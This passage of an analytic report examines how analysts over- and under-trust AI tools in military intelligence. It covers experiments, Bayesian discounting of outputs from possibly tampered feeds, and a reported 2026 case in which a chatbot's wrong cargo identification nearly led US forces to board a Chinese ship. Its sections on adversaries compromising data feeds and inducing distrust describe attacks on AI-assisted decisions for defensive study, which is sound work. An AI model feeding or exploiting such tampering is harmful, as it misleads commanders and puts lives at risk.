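That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn also gave each participant a score combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer on an AI's advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for the highest scores. They attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know nothing about it are wary and those who know a lot can judge when to follow it.

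The curve alone can't establish that, because it shows only how often people switched answers. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people refuse bad advice, or that they refuse advice of all kinds. Horowitz and Kahn give better support in a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice. Among switches that either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the share that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the results at the top of the scale come from few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

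Participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching in this experiment may have been sensible behaviour by people who knew they couldn't tell the aircraft apart.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. Cadets changed their answer in 14% of the tasks where they could, and the comparison group did so in 23%. Elsewhere, the paper gives these figures as 6.5% and 11.6%. Either way, cadets changed their answers between half and two-thirds as often as the others did.

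The researchers measured over-reliance using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals appear to include both right and wrong advice, in about equal amounts, so the rates for wrong advice alone would be roughly twice as high.

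A regression on 870 trials with wrong AI advice gives a similar result. It adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and allows for several answers coming from the same person. It predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). A cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of those of a comparable member of the public (95% confidence interval 19% to 81%; coefficient −0.937, standard error 0.371).

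The cadets resisted wrong advice better in this test, but this may not have come from better calibrated trust, because they were also much better at the task. They averaged 77% in practice, while the public averaged 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to listen to an adviser.

The regression provides some evidence against this explanation, because the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which had almost no effect. But five rounds are a rough measure of skill. A person who can identify 70% of aircraft will get three or fewer out of five right nearly half the time. Adjusting for such a rough measure leaves some of the effect of skill in the gap between the groups. The practice rounds also had no time limit, unlike the trials. In the full nine-country sample, practice scores did matter. People with perfect scores changed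 their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI caused the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression doesn't support this explanation, because although cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 on average, against 0.25), this score did not predict who followed wrong advice. Unlike the comparison group, the cadets also had won places at a selective academy, received a small amount of course credit for taking part, and were training for a career in which identifying aircraft might matter.

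The comparison is harder still because the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little since then. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful because many people began using chatbots in those years. The researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Testing a new civilian sample alongside the cadets in 2025 would have settled the matter.

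Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the experiment supports. The researchers did not train the cadets or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The study is less useful on under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But only about half the trials contained correct advice, so these figures would mean people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If so, the study can't show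 how often either group rejected correct advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the public changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group responded much to whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The cadets' attention to testing is promising, because it is a good habit when the testing record is accurate. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it did not help them.

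### Trust among people doing intelligence work

Identifying aircraft is only a small part of what analysts do. *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance* (Hoye, Caylor and colleagues, 2018) tested tasks closer to ordinary analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 458 people to one of three schemes in which an automated aid annotated text, then gave them three simulated intelligence tasks. People who trusted the aid more performed better across the tasks, and this relationship did not differ significantly between annotation schemes.

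Hoye and colleagues' result does not mean that analysts should trust their tools more. If an aid is usually right, people who follow it will tend to do well, and people who do well with an aid may come to trust it. The result is little evidence of how the trusting participants would have done with a bad aid. The study examined whether trust helps performance, not whether trust falls when it should.

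People who use AI in real intelligence work describe more varied reasons for trusting it. Researchers collected accounts of incidents in which these users gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The two most prominent factors were how well the tool performed and whether it could explain its output, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Trust also depended on other people, including the tool's developers and those who used its outputs, and on whether users were involved in the tool's development.

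Accounts like these are closer to the job than any laboratory task, but they depend on what people noticed and remembered. Interviews will tend to miss successful deceptions and unnoticed errors, because an analyst can't describe a wrong output that she accepted and never discovered was wrong.

### People who give AI too little weight

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues runs counter to most warnings about automation bias. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement. The AI tool was GPT-4o without web access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its probabilities, so that when it gave statements a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them were. They explained this to the participants and tested their understanding.

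Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the tool (73.3%). When the tool put the probability at 50%, their own judgment helped, and they were right 62% of the time. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the tool alone because they overruled it too often.

People may overrule a tool because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. A simple model of how people combine two sources of information separates these explanations:

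log-odds(p) = b · log-odds(x) + c · log-odds(s).

Here p is the person's final probability, x is the tool's probability, and s is the probability that the person's own evidence would justify alone. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The weight b measures how strongly the person responds to the tool, and c measures how strongly she responds to her own evidence. Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with.

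Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers gave the tool slightly too little weight (b = 0.8) and their own evidence far too much (c = 1.6). In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, professional radiologists weighed their own evidence about right (c = 0.87) but largely ignored the AI (b = 0.26).

Suppose a tool gives an 80% chance that a photograph shows a missile launcher, while the analyst's own reading justifies only 30%. With correct weights she would arrive at 63% and report a probable launcher. With the fact-checkers' weights she would arrive at 44%, and with the radiologists' at 41%, so in both cases she would report that there probably wasn't one. Because the same mistake has a different cause in each case, showing her the tool's track record might help if she were like the radiologists, but would do less if she overrated her own reading of photographs.

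In a more flexible analysis, overconfidence was also the main problem. Correcting it would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. Participants' own ratings fit this explanation, since 29% of the statements they rated definitely false were true.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two studies that used different tasks. If it is right, intelligence analysts may resemble the radiologists more than the fact-checkers, and would tend to rely too little on a good tool.

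In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements. In some, the tool decided alone whenever it was confident, and people decided the other cases.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide without the tool | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the tool's probability | 72.3% |
| Tool decides everything | 73.3% |
| Tool decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
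| Tool decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Keeping a person in charge of every decision produced worse results than leaving them all to the tool. The best arrangement used people only where the tool's confidence was low, and showing them its probability then made almost no difference. Automating the high-confidence cases raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%.

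An intelligence agency should be cautious about copying this arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues had tens of thousands of statements with known answers to calibrate the tool on, they counted every mistake as equally harmful, and nobody was trying to fool the tool. Under the same arrangement, an adversary who hid aircraft well enough to make a tool report "empty" with high confidence would also keep the result from being checked by an analyst, the only person who might have noticed the error.

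The experiment shows that under-reliance hurts performance even when people know that a tool's probabilities are accurate. The result is also consistent with the pooled experiments by Berger and her co-authors, in which people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only about a third of the time. Under-reliance was at least as common as over-reliance in these civilian experiments, although over-reliance gets more attention in military debates.

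### Two military accidents

Writers on military AI often illustrate the two errors with accidents that long predate today's AI tools. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output in favour of their own wrong judgement. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

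On that account the crew clearly under-relied on the system. Calling this algorithm aversion is a stronger claim, because the term implies that people reject an algorithm they have reason to believe is the better guide. A crew that expected an attack might have discounted any evidence against one, including a correct report from a sailor. Some crew members might also have missed or misread the system's output in the confusion. We would need to know what each crew member saw and why they discounted it to decide between these explanations. The case is good evidence that stress can lead people to override a correct system, but weaker evidence that they did so because it was a machine.

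The second example comes from 2003, when American-made Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated functions that tracked aircraft and told friend from enemy. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

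The Patriot case fits over-reliance well, since a wrong output contributed to a fatal decision. It fits automation bias less well, because operators who follow the default settings may be doing what their organisation taught them, even if they would have preferred to look for more evidence. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame senior decisions, not the operator's psychology, when rules tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse", for automation introduced without regard for the people who must work with it, may describe the Patriot accidents better. Training operators to be more sceptical would probably have achieved little unless the default settings also changed.

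### Conditions that favour each error

Several conditions seem to make analysts more likely to accept wrong outputs or to reject right ones, though some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

| Condition | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, little time | Over-reliance | Harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points in Horowitz and Kahn, but advice is also worth more when a task is hard |
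| Long run of correct outputs | Over-reliance | Lyell and Coiera's review, which covers many experiments |
| Low skill at the task | Over-reliance | Practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn, though switching may be sensible for people who are guessing |
| Rules or settings that favour the system | Over-reliance | The Patriot accidents |
| Too much confidence in one's own judgement | Under-reliance | Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and Ma and colleagues |
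| A recent visible error | Under-reliance | Experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors |
| Professional distrust of outside advice | Under-reliance | One study of radiologists |

Several of these conditions can act on the same analyst. A specialist who has studied one country's navy for fifteen years may dismiss a correct label on a ship because she is sure she knows the ship's class. An hour later she may accept a bad translation from a language she can't read, because she has a deadline and the tool has always worked for her.

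The effect of stress is less clear. Analysts under time pressure can check less, which should make them more likely to accept the tool's answer, yet the *Vincennes* crew overrode a correct system under extreme stress. Stress may make people hold on to whatever they already believe. If so, an analyst who had already formed her own view would keep it, while one who had read the AI's output before looking at the evidence would keep the AI's answer.

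## How much weight an output deserves when its data may be compromised

An analyst who suspects that an adversary has tampered with a tool's data still has to decide what to do with the tool's next report. The analyst can use probability theory to discount the report without ignoring it, but this requires an estimate of how likely the tampering is, and nobody can make that estimate with much confidence.

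### Discounting a report

Suppose a tool monitors a satellite feed for signs that a missile battery is preparing to fire. While the feed is intact, the tool reports a threat with probability s when there is one and with probability f when there isn't. With probability c, an adversary has compromised the feed, in which case the tool always reports a threat. An adversary might do this to provoke an alert that wastes resources or to draw an attack on an empty field.

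The weight of a report depends on how many times more probable it is when the threat is real than when it isn't. This is the likelihood ratio:

LR = ((1 − c)s + c) / ((1 − c)f + c).

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first term covers an intact feed and the second covers a compromised one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio to give the odds after it, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes.

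As an example with invented numbers, suppose s is 0.9, f is 0.05, and the analyst put the chance of a threat at 10% before the report, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the feed is certainly intact, the ratio is 18 and the odds become 18 to 9, or a 67% chance.

| Chance that the feed is compromised (c) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a threat after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 67% |
| 1% | 15 | 63% |
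| 10% | 6.3 | 41% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 24% |

A modest suspicion of compromise means a report deserves much less weight, because an intact tool rarely raises a false alarm. With c at 10%, the chance of a report when there is no threat almost triples, from 5% to 14.5%, while the chance of a report when there is a threat rises only from 90% to 91%.

A better tool would not help much, because even one that never made a mistake on an intact feed would have a ratio of only 1/c, which is 10 when c is 10%. Once tampering is the main source of false reports, an agency gains more from securing the feed than from improving the tool.

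An adversary may prefer to hide a threat, in which case a compromised tool gives an all-clear. With the same numbers, an all-clear from an intact feed lowers the chance of a threat from 10% to 1.2%. If c is 10%, the all-clear lowers the chance only to 2.2%, and if c is 30%, only to 4.1%. These chances all look small, but the last is more than three times the first, which matters if a missed attack would be a disaster.

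### Two tools on one feed

Analysts reasonably look for a second source before they believe a surprising report. If two tools are sound and err independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, which raises the chance of a threat from 10% to 97%.

If both tools read the same feed, an adversary who compromises it gets two false reports for the price of one. The ratio is then

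((1 − c)s² + c) / ((1 − c)f² + c),

which comes to 8.1 when c is 10%, compared with 6.3 for one tool. The analyst should move from 41% to 47%, not to 97%. The second tool has nearly ruled out an ordinary mistake by the software, but it has done nothing to rule out a false feed.

Adding more tools eventually weakens the evidence. The ratio falls to 7.6 if three tools on the feed all report a threat, and to 4.1 if ten do. Each intact tool misses a tenth of real threats, so ten intact tools would all report a real one only about 35% of the time. Compromised tools always agree, so agreement among many tools starts to suggest tampering.

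Adding a second feed strengthens the evidence much more than adding a second tool that reads the same feed. If two tools read separate feeds, each with its own 10% chance of being compromised, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 39 and raises the chance of a threat to 81%. This assumes that an adversary who gets into one feed is no more likely to get into the other, which is optimistic if the same contractor runs both.

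Software that counts sources can encourage users to treat them as independent when they aren't. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) studied a search task in which the display showed how many sensors had detected an object and how old the data were. In that task, a higher count meant a more reliable aid, so users did well to learn from it. But trusting a higher count would mislead them if three sensors passed their data through one compromised link. Three intelligence reports that all trace back to one planted article create the same false corroboration.

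### When to act and when to check

A 41% chance of a threat may or may not justify an alert, depending on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let p be the chance that the threat is real. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm loses 10 points and a miss loses 20, the threshold for acting is one third. The analyst's commander should act on the report if c is zero (a probability of 67%) or 10% (41%), but not if it is 30% (24%). If a miss lost 40 points, the threshold would be 20% and he should act in all three cases.

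He may also be able to wait for an independent check, such as a reconnaissance flight. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a threat. With c at 10%, acting at once loses an average of 5.9 points, because there is a 59% chance of a false alarm. Acting only if the check confirms the threat loses an average of 1.4 points. The check therefore saves an average of 4.5 points, and he should wait for it if the delay would lose him less than that.

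| c | Chance of a threat | Best decision without a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Act | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 41% | Act | 4.5 points |
| 30% | 24% | Don't act | 3.5 points |

If the penalty for the delay is 3 points, the check is worth waiting for in the other two cases, but not when the feed is certainly intact. It is most valuable when the chance of a threat is near the threshold, where the decision could easily go either way. It has no value when it can't change the decision. For example, if the penalty for a miss were 1,000 points, the threshold would be 1%, and even a negative result from the flight would leave a 7% chance of a threat. The commander would act whatever the flight found, so he would have no reason to wait for it.

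The calculation uses the same harm for the delay whether or not the threat is real. An hour's wait does most harm when missiles are on their way, so when the threat is likely, the check is worth somewhat less than the table shows.

### Nobody knows how likely tampering is

An agency can measure s and f by running the tool on photographs with known answers, but it has to estimate c from evidence such as past intrusions, the number of people with access to the feed and whether an adversary would gain from this particular report. Given the same evidence, one sensible analyst could estimate c at 2% and another at 20%.

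The analyst doesn't always need a precise figure, though. In the example, a report must have a ratio of at least 4.5 to raise the chance of a threat from 10% to one third, which it has as long as c is below about 16%. She only has to judge whether c is above or below that level. If she thinks it is between 2% and 10%, she can recommend acting without narrowing the range further.

The problem is harder when the adversary can choose when to tamper with the data. Suppose the feed is compromised on 1% of days, so the analyst discounts a report slightly and arrives at 63%. If the adversary has saved its access for a crisis, c might be 50% that day, and the right answer would be 17%. A year of accurate reports can't rule this out, because an adversary who is waiting leaves the tool alone. The analyst should therefore raise c whenever a false report would be especially useful to someone, though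 the analyst tends to have the least time to think about it on those days.

Users are also unlikely to learn c from experience unless someone tells them when the tool was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a model's record made no difference.

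The researchers chose questions that people find hard. Other students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants could seldom have spotted the model's errors by themselves. A specialist would do better on her own subject, but many intelligence questions are at least as hard for the person asking, and feedback on them is slow.

Even with feedback, people adjust their trust slowly. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 participants scripted AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. They also carried their estimates from one task to the next, although the accuracies were unrelated. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with one 3 to 4 points higher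 at the start of the next. An analyst whose assistant has translated well all morning may therefore trust it too much when she asks it about a photograph, and may be slow to lower that trust if somebody has altered the image data.

### What warnings do to users

The simplest response to possible tampering is a standing notice that outputs may be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such a notice on a language model's advice, ending every answer with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the user's own problem. The paper acknowledges that the effect might not last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more, but that work is exploratory and doesn't establish the effect. A notice that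 appears on every output also can't help users tell which ones are sound.

A warning about a specific flaw gives people some information. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a warning in two experiments, each with 126 people who had to decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time throughout, but for some participants it displayed an average confidence of 80%, which made it overconfident. In the first experiment nobody told these participants, and only 26% of them noticed. In the second, participants read beforehand that the AI was overconfident and practised on ten photographs with feedback, and 74% recognised the problem.

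The warned group followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, with a misuse rate of 32% against 41% for the unwarned group. But they also rejected more of its right suggestions, with a disuse rate of 80% against 73%. The AI's help raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points in the warned group and 7.2 in the unwarned group, a difference well within chance. The unwarned group also adopted the AI's advice about 70% of the time, so Li and colleagues must count disuse differently from the under-reliance rate defined earlier. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than the levels.

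Other participants worked with an AI that displayed only 60% confidence, and those in the second experiment read that it was more accurate than this figure suggested. On average they rated its accuracy lower than people who had read nothing did, 4.4 against 5.0, although the statement should have raised their trust in its suggestions. The practice feedback doesn't explain this, because a third group received the same feedback along with a statement that the AI's confidence was accurate, and their trust hardly changed. People seem to have taken in that something was wrong with the AI and trusted it less in general, even when the problem was that its confidence was too low.

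Some specific information raises trust instead. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told how often a target-recognition system raised false alarms trusted it more than people who were not. But they trusted a system with many false alarms as much as one with few, so they may have been reassured by being given a figure, regardless of what it was.

Analysts given the estimate of c itself might also interpret it inconsistently. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, describes research on presenting uncertainty in intelligence analysis, in which analysts responded slightly more to words such as "likely" than to visual displays but interpreted every format inconsistently. One reader could easily take a notice that a feed is "possibly compromised" to mean a 5% chance and another a 40% chance, which in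 the example would lead them to opposite decisions.

The closest test of a tampered AI adviser is *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of people using a possibly compromised chatbot that gave bad advice on computer security. The title appears to quote a participant who followed the chatbot's advice without trusting it, perhaps because no other source of instructions was available.

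### After an error

The conclusion an analyst should draw from a tool's mistake depends on the cause. If a vehicle label was wrong because of snow, the estimate of c can stay the same. If nobody can explain the mistake, the estimate should go up. If investigators find that an adversary altered the feed between Monday and Wednesday, the outputs from those days deserve almost no weight, but Friday's may deserve their usual weight if the repair is sound.

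The circumstances of a mistake also affect how much trust people lose. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants used an automated aid to pick out images they had seen before, and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. Trust fell more after a mistake by the aid when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and marginally more when the participant had got the answer right without help. The second reaction makes some sense, because an aid that fails on easy cases may be a poor one. The first is harder to justify, because a mistake is the same evidence about an aid whether or not somebody caught it in time.

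Disclosing a system's uncertainty beforehand probably helps. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2020 study in which users lost less trust after a failure if the system had done this. They also cite work suggesting that users benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is. There is less evidence on explanations given after a failure, and none of these studies involved sabotage. An explanation that would restore trust after a software fault might not do so if an enemy caused the failure and could try again.

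### Distrust of sound tools

Analysts usually work with several tools at once, and one tool's failure can reduce trust in the others. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) had participants monitor eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Participants relied less on the perfect aids too, and the effect was stronger when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed problems. A planted false alarm may therefore reduce analysts' trust in their other tools more than a hidden threat would, even after everyone knows the alarm was false.

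Distrust can spread beyond a single display. Biswas and colleagues describe research on a "one bad apple" effect, the subject of *One Bad Apple* (2024), in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. But people who supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function lost trust only in the one that had become less reliable. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, say it is unresolved whether users judge a system's parts separately or as a whole.

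Distrust should spread between tools that share a feed, although researchers tend to treat such spreading as an error, and for Tunstall's seven perfect aids it was one. If the image-recognition tool has been receiving false data, so has the change-detection tool on the same feed, and the analyst should distrust both. She should go on trusting a translation tool unconnected to that feed. To decide which tools to distrust, she has to know which ones share which data, and most screens don't show this.

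### How an adversary gains from under-trust

An adversary can benefit from suspicion of the data without corrupting any of it. Suppose the feed in the example is intact, so the analyst should put the chance at 67% and the commander should act. If a rumour convinces her that c is 30%, she will put the chance at 24% and he won't act. Not acting when the chance is 67% loses 13.3 points on average, against 3.3 for acting. The adversary has then disabled a working tool with only a rumour, and inspecting the feed won't reveal the problem because the feed has no fault.

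A small attack can work in the same way. *Position* (2025), which examines attacks on teams of people and AI systems, points out that a successful attack also signals that the system is unreliable, which leads users to disengage from later help. Lebiere and colleagues argue that an attacker who can degrade a tool only occasionally can benefit either if users fail to notice and keep relying on it, or if they give it up although it still works most of the time.

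Lebiere and colleagues explored the second possibility with a computer model of human memory and learning. On each trial, the simulated users chose between an instant automated aid that was 70% reliable and a slower human commander who was always right. When the display showed only the age of the data, they chose the commander 28% of the time. Scattered extra failures, which cut the aid's reliability to about 63%, raised this to 40%. Concentrating the same number of failures in the first third of the session raised it to 49%, because the simulated users had not yet learned to trust the aid. Their trust also took time to recover after the attack ended.

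The researchers fitted the model to data from only 16 people, so the percentages are predictions that still need testing. If they hold for people, the first weeks after an agency introduces a tool are a bad time for unexplained errors. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023) reports an experiment with people that examined which tasks the attacks hit, not how early they came. The AI lost more trust when it failed on tasks where people were confident of their own answers.

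### Whether to warn

If an organisation suspects tampering and warns its analysts, they may abandon the tool, but if it says nothing, they may believe false outputs. To roughly illustrate the stakes with the invented numbers, suppose there is a real threat on 100 of 1,000 occasions. One commander acts on every report, and another has stopped using the tool. The second never acts, because a 10% chance of a threat is below his threshold for acting.

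| True value of c | Cost of acting on every report | Cost of ignoring the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 points | 2,000 points |
| 10% | 1,485 points | 2,000 points |
| 30% | 3,155 points | 2,000 points |

Until c passes 16%, rejecting every output does more harm than continuing to use the tool, so a warning that leads analysts to reject everything is harmful over quite a wide range of real suspicion. Above 16%, failing to warn analysts does harm. Which of the two is worse depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is. If misses did less harm, the tool would be worth abandoning at a lower value of c.

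The experiments don't support warning everybody all the time. They are less clear about specific warnings. Li and colleagues' participants received one and did no better, but they could do little with it except accept or refuse the AI's suggestions. They knew that the AI's confidence was too high, but they couldn't find out which suggestions were wrong or consult another source. A warning that names the affected feed and dates, lists the tools that don't use that feed, and points to an independent check would give an analyst better options than rejecting everything. These experiments don't show whether trained analysts would use such a warning well, because none of them told analysts that an adversary had corrupted a particular feed.

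Srinivasan and Thomason tested a system that adjusted its message to the user's level of trust. When trust was high, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance in almost all settings. When trust was low, it added reasons in the answer's favour, which reduced under-reliance. This is promising for a tool whose errors are accidental. With a compromised feed, though, the reasons in favour could come from the same false data, and the system would show them to users who were right to distrust it.

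The table omits one harm of not telling analysts that a feed is compromised. If they later discover that their managers knew, they may stop believing assurances about any feed, and only an assurance can persuade them to use a tool again after it is repaired.

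## How an AI error reaches a decision-maker

Commanders and ministers rarely see an AI tool's answer directly. They read a report that an analyst wrote from it, or hear a briefing that someone else prepared from the report. Each person in this chain can catch an error, but usually knows less than the one before about where a claim came from.

### From query to order

In this invented example, an analyst asks a chatbot about a merchant ship's manifest (its cargo list). The manifest includes vacuum pumps, which many ordinary factories use but which can also serve in a uranium enrichment plant.

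| Step | Wording | What the next person doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "What on this manifest could a nuclear weapons programme use?" | That the question asked for something suspicious |
| Answer | "The vacuum pumps may be for uranium enrichment." | That a chatbot, not a document, linked the pumps to enrichment |
| Analyst's draft | "The ship is carrying pumps suitable for uranium enrichment." | Whether the analyst checked that link |
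| Formatted report | "The ship is probably carrying enrichment equipment." | Which part of the claim has a source |
| Briefing | "The ship has nuclear components on board." | That the report said "probably" |
| Order | "Stop the ship and search it." | What the evidence was |

The analyst can catch the error most easily, because she knows what she asked, still has the chatbot's "may" in front of her and can open the manifest. But the manifest will only confirm that the pumps are on board, so she also needs to ask a specialist whether pumps of that type are useful for enrichment. Her supervisor could ask the same question if the draft shows that the link is an inference.

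A report in the standard layout has the same headings and markings whether the work behind it took three weeks or ten minutes. Rushed reports by inexperienced analysts sometimes used to look rushed, which gave reviewers a reason to read them more carefully. A language model can give every report the same polish, which can remove that warning sign.

Later readers are less able to check the claim. The officer who prepares the briefing can call the author, but may have only an hour and a dozen other reports to read. The commander can ask how anyone knows what the pumps are for. The boarding party can't check the claim until it opens the crates, and by then the risk has already been taken.

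Having several people review a claim in turn may offer less protection than it seems to. If the analyst, her supervisor, the briefing officer and the commander's staff each caught half of all errors independently, only one error in 16 would get past all four. But if the other three check only the wording and rely on the analyst to check the sources, they will miss false claims that are well written and fit what they expect, and the half that the analyst misses will reach the commander.

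### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an AI error got most of the way to a decision-maker. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

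An analyst at a US special operations command wrote the report. According to the Hindustan Times account of CNN's story, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

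The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was "formatted like any other" and that commanders treated it as accurate. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. CNN had four sources for this, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), but only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air.

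Officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the planned operation. They found that its author had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

CNN quotes a single source who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* attributes the second remark to a different person, which makes the account seem better supported than it is. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) points out that the public evidence can't settle whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

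All four sources are anonymous. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. A defence official who replied to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

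The accounts also disagree about how the chatbot got its evidence. According to the Hindustan Times, it drew on signals intelligence held by the government, so the analyst may never have seen some of what it used. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot the material, and so could at least have compared its answer with that material.

Most of the coverage calls the error a hallucination, but outsiders don't know what the cargo was, so they can't tell whether the chatbot invented an item or misjudged a real one, as with the pumps in the example above. Reading the manifest would have exposed an invented item in minutes, but catching a misjudged one might have required a specialist.

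### What failed and what worked

The error first got past the analyst, who either didn't compare the chatbot's answer with the evidence or did so and missed the error. TechRadar notes that there is no information about what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, so it is unknown whether a supervisor approved it.

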